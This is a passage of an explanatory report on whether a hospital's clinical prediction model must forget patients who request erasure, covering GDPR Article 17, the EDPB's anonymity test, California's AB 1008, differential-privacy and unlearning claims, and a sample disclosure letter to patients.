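Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay". The wording is the same in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The law firm Fieldfisher's copy of the article, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, lists the grounds for erasure. For example, a patient can demand erasure if the hospital no longer needs her data for their original purpose, or if she withdraws her consent and the hospital has no other legal ground for using them. If the hospital relied on its own "legitimate interest" instead of consent,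 she has to object to the processing, and the hospital can refuse if it has overriding reasons.

*The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions, including legal obligations, public health, scientific research and legal claims. Hospitals usually have to keep treatment files for some years, so the hospital can probably refuse to erase a patient's file but still remove it from the training data.

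Under the Regulation, the research exception applies only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or "seriously impair" it. Removing one record in 10,000 is very unlikely to do that. Losing a fifth of the records on group B might, and the hospital could then use its accuracy tests for that group as evidence. But it would be hard to describe a model that doctors use on the ward as research.

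Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't define "undue delay". Removing several patients in one update makes it harder for outsiders to identify them by comparing versions of the model, but patients who ask early have to wait longer. An organisation normally has one month to tell a person what it has done about a request. The hospital could therefore take each record out of the training files immediately and retrain on a fixed day each month.

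### When a model counts as anonymous

Article 17 covers the model only if the model contains personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, whether trained models contain personal data. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, so regulators have to decide case by case.

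Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data from the model itself, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. This must be true for every person in the training data, given all the means that the hospital or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. A low average risk across patients is therefore not enough if a few patients in group B are highly exposed. Tests that use only the model's predictions aren't enough either, because the EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model. Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one.

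Webinar slides by the board's staff list the attacks to test (EDPB, 2025). Besides membership inference, they include attribute inference (guessing a missing fact about a person), regurgitation (getting the model to repeat its training data), inversion and reconstruction (working back from the model to the data) and exfiltration (copying data out). The opinion's footnotes cite the paper that introduced LiRA and the paper arguing that such attacks can't prove that a model used someone's data.

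A DP guarantee fits this test well because it covers every record and every kind of access, and better attacks can't weaken it. But the board gives no number for "insignificant". If an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient was in the data, access to the model can raise that to at most 2.7% at an epsilon of 1, and 97% at an epsilon of 8, apart from the small delta. The hospital could argue that the rise to 2.7% is insignificant, but at an epsilon of 8 it would have to rely on attack tests. The board also states that no single measure on its list is conclusive.

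### A legal test that resembles differential privacy

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for public comment until 30 October (Inside Privacy, 2026). Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record in them, link them to other data about the same person, or infer something specific and meaningful about that person.

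The draft includes a method for judging an inference when nobody can trace how it arose, as with a neural network. The assessor produces the result twice, once from the full data and once without the person's records. If the inference about John Smith works equally well both times, it came from data about the population at large. The second result is what this report calls the retrained reference, and DP limits how far the first can differ from it. The draft also treats general knowledge as DP does. If a bank learns from old loans that people with certain attributes tend not to repay, and applies this to a new applicant, the old loan data can still be anonymous.

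The match isn't perfect. A footnote in the draft ties an inference to the person only if it leads to a significantly different belief about her than the comparison data would, one "on which an action could turn". Unlike DP, it doesn't put a number on that difference. The copy without her records also leaves out everything else that relates to her, such as a mention in her husband's file. A guarantee for her own file doesn't cover such mentions.

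The EDPB offers two ways to apply the criteria. The simplified approach ignores differences in what people know and can do, which is close to assuming the well-informed attacker of DP. Under the contextual approach, the assessor asks what each recipient could realistically do, so a model might be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for a partner. Kaissis and colleagues' figures for an attacker who lacks the full training data would suit this approach. The board warns that a contextual assessor may overlook somebody's means and wrongly declare the data anonymous. A security breach may also require a new assessment if the old one relied on keeping some information secret. A DP guarantee still holds if the other patients' records leak, so a hospital with such a guarantee has less to reassess.

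### California's rule about AI systems

Under California law, an AI system can hold personal information, but the statute doesn't settle how to tell when one does. The governor signed the bill, AB 1008, on 28 September 2024, according to Francis, Do and Gray in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the privacy group EPIC. Under the amended California Consumer Privacy Act, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The Act exempts much medical information that other privacy laws cover, so the rule matters more to the developer of a general language model than to a hospital.

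The state's privacy regulator said in a memo to its board (CPPA, 2024) that the bill underscores that personal information can take many forms. The trade association CCIA (2024) and its allies asked the governor to veto it, calling the passage on AI "inaccurate and misleading" and arguing that it would create confusion where none existed. That objection is weak for a language model that outputs someone's address, but stronger for a model that returns only a probability.

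The enacted version of the bill names AI systems, so a developer could argue that a system with a reliable filter can't output the information, although the weights still contain it. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes another version that named "the model weights of artificial neural networks" instead. A filter on the outputs would have made no difference under that wording.

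### Changes to EU law that are still pending

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The member states announced their joint position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament should agree on its own position in February, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only then. On 26 November, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reported that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed the proposed change. A separate package that simplifies the EU's rules on AI received final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

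The Council wants to let companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interest, with a right to object. Patients whose data was used on that basis would have no consent to withdraw, so their erasure requests would depend on an objection. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the safeguards in the Council's text add nothing, because they would apply anyway.

The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the board's test for models would probably still apply. The Commission also acknowledges in its draft that an AI model may in some instances retain personal data, in a sentence quoted in WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda*.

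According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's proposal would require developers to try to avoid collecting sensitive data such as health records, and to remove any that remained unless this took disproportionate effort. The hospital couldn't use this exception for its patients' records, because it chose them deliberately. In any case, it has to follow the present law until the institutions agree.

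### Whether a certificate is enough

The legal tests concern different things, so no single technical result answers all of them.

| Legal text | What it concerns | Evidence that helps | What that evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 17 | Personal data the hospital holds, in its files and perhaps in the model | Deletion logs, retraining, an unlearning certificate | Copies of the old model that partners still have |
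| The EDPB's test for models | What anyone could extract or infer about each person in the training data | DP with a small epsilon, attack tests | An unlearning certificate covers only the people who left |
| California's AB 1008 | Whether a system can output personal information | Extraction tests with reworded questions | Questions that nobody tried |

None of these rules covers the model's accuracy for the 160 patients who remain in group B. The hospital's duties to them come from other sources, such as equality law and the rules on medical devices. Neither DP nor an unlearning certificate limits the difference in accuracy between groups.

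The EDPB documents do not settle whether a DP guarantee or an unlearning certificate satisfies an erasure request. None of the Irish regulator's four questions was about erasure requests, and the draft guidelines expressly give no guidance on legal duties to erase the original data.

The case for accepting a certificate starts from the definition of personal data. If the hospital's use of the woman's record barely changes how likely the model is to behave as it does, little in the model relates to her, so there is nothing left to erase. The board's opinion supports looking at the model's present state instead of its history. If a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation, and in the board's view the earlier breach shouldn't affect that operation.

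However, a patient who withdraws consent is asking the hospital to stop using her data, and an unchanged DP model is still partly a product of her record. A regulator also can't verify a certificate by inspecting the weights. Certificates can rest on false assumptions, as researchers found when they audited the Newton-type update on neural networks.

The argument for a certificate is convincing when the unlearning epsilon is small, covers all the deletions together and is measured against ordinary retraining. It is weak for an unchanged model after 40 deletion requests, when the joint epsilon may be 40. A hospital with a small prediction model can avoid the dispute by retraining. Regulators who disagree with an organisation's choice have wide discretion. The law firm A&O Shearman lists fines, temporary limits on processing and erasure of unlawfully processed data among the measures available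 to them.

### What a claim has to state

The most detailed official guidance on DP claims is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as SP 800-226. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. DP can't support that promise because it only limits the risk.

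Near and colleagues arrange the factors behind a guarantee in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. Epsilon and the privacy unit are at the top and depend on the layers below, which include correct software, security and how the organisation collects its data. A supplier who quotes only an epsilon has left out the lower layers. For a claim about forgetting, the hospital also needs items that a DP claim doesn't require.

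| Item | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|
| Privacy unit | Whether epsilon covers one admission or all of a patient's data |
| Epsilon, delta, and whether neighbouring data sets add or replace a record | How strong the guarantee is; the choice of convention alone can double epsilon |
| Reference procedure | Whether "forgotten" means close to ordinary retraining or to something noisier |
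| Number of deletions covered | Whether the guarantee still holds for 40 people together |
| Attack, number of people tested, true and false positive rates | Whether a failed attack means anything |
| Accuracy for each group, before and after | Who pays for the removal |

When only 40 patients are tested, an attack that flags none of them could still have a true positive rate of up to about 7%.

### A statement the hospital could defend

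If the hospital trained the original model with DP and has now retrained it, the hospital could write the following to each of the 40 patients. The figures are invented.

> We trained our model for predicting complications on the records of 10,000 patients. You and 39 others have asked us to erase your data. We took your record out of the training files on 2 March, and on 9 March we trained a new model from scratch on the other 9,960 patients, without using your record to choose its settings. An outside inspector checked the files and watched the training. We no longer use the old model. We still keep your treatment file, because the law requires it, but we don't train models on it. We trained both models with differential privacy, counting everything in a patient's file as one record. For adding or removing one record, epsilon is 1 and delta is 0.00001. Your record therefore changed the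 probability of any result from the old model by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a very small allowance. This limit also applies to the copies of the old model that two partner hospitals received and may still have. The new model covers all 40 erasures. If one more patient asks, we will keep it and rely on its guarantee for a single record. At the second request, we will train again. We tested the training program with 1,000 fictitious patients, adding 500 to the data and leaving out the rest. The likelihood ratio attack, using 256 reference models, correctly flagged 7 of those we had added (1.4%) and wrongly flagged 5 of those we had left out (1%). At that false positive rate, our guarantee allows at most about 2.7% correct. We also tested both models on new patients. Accuracy went from 88.0% to 87.9% in group A and from 82.0% to 80.7% in group B. Of 400 patients in group A with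 complications, the old model missed 80 and the new one 82. Of 90 in group B, the old model missed 36 and the new one 40. Because group B is so small, the new model's true rate of missed complications there could be anywhere from 34% to 55%. The new model can still reflect what other patients' records show, including a risk that runs in your family.

The first paragraph is enough for most patients, but the hospital should send the rest to the regulator and to anyone who asks. The attack test uses fictitious patients because the DP guarantee doesn't cover exact figures calculated from real training records. Patients who stay need a different letter because both models used their records, so their epsilon is up to 2.

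The second and third paragraphs would change if the hospital used another method. For a certified update, it would give the joint unlearning epsilon for all 40 patients and name the reference. For a heuristic, it would have to say that it has no epsilon, and report how often an attack could tell the unlearned model from retrained ones for the worst-protected patient.

### "Your data has been removed from our AI"

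A supplier might suggest this shorter sentence instead. The hospital could send it after retraining the model, but also after deleting a row from a database, filtering the model's answers or running an untested heuristic. The patient couldn't tell which of these had happened, and a regulator would find no date, procedure or number to check.

"Your data" could mean a patient's training record, her treatment file or every letter that mentions her. "Our AI" could exclude partners' copies and any smaller model they trained to imitate the old one. Even after full retraining, when the claim is arguably true, it misleads a patient who concludes that the model can no longer reveal anything about her family's mutation.

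Promises of deletion can also have legal consequences. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The commission alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. Because the order covered whole models, the commission didn't have to decide whether unlearning would have been enough.
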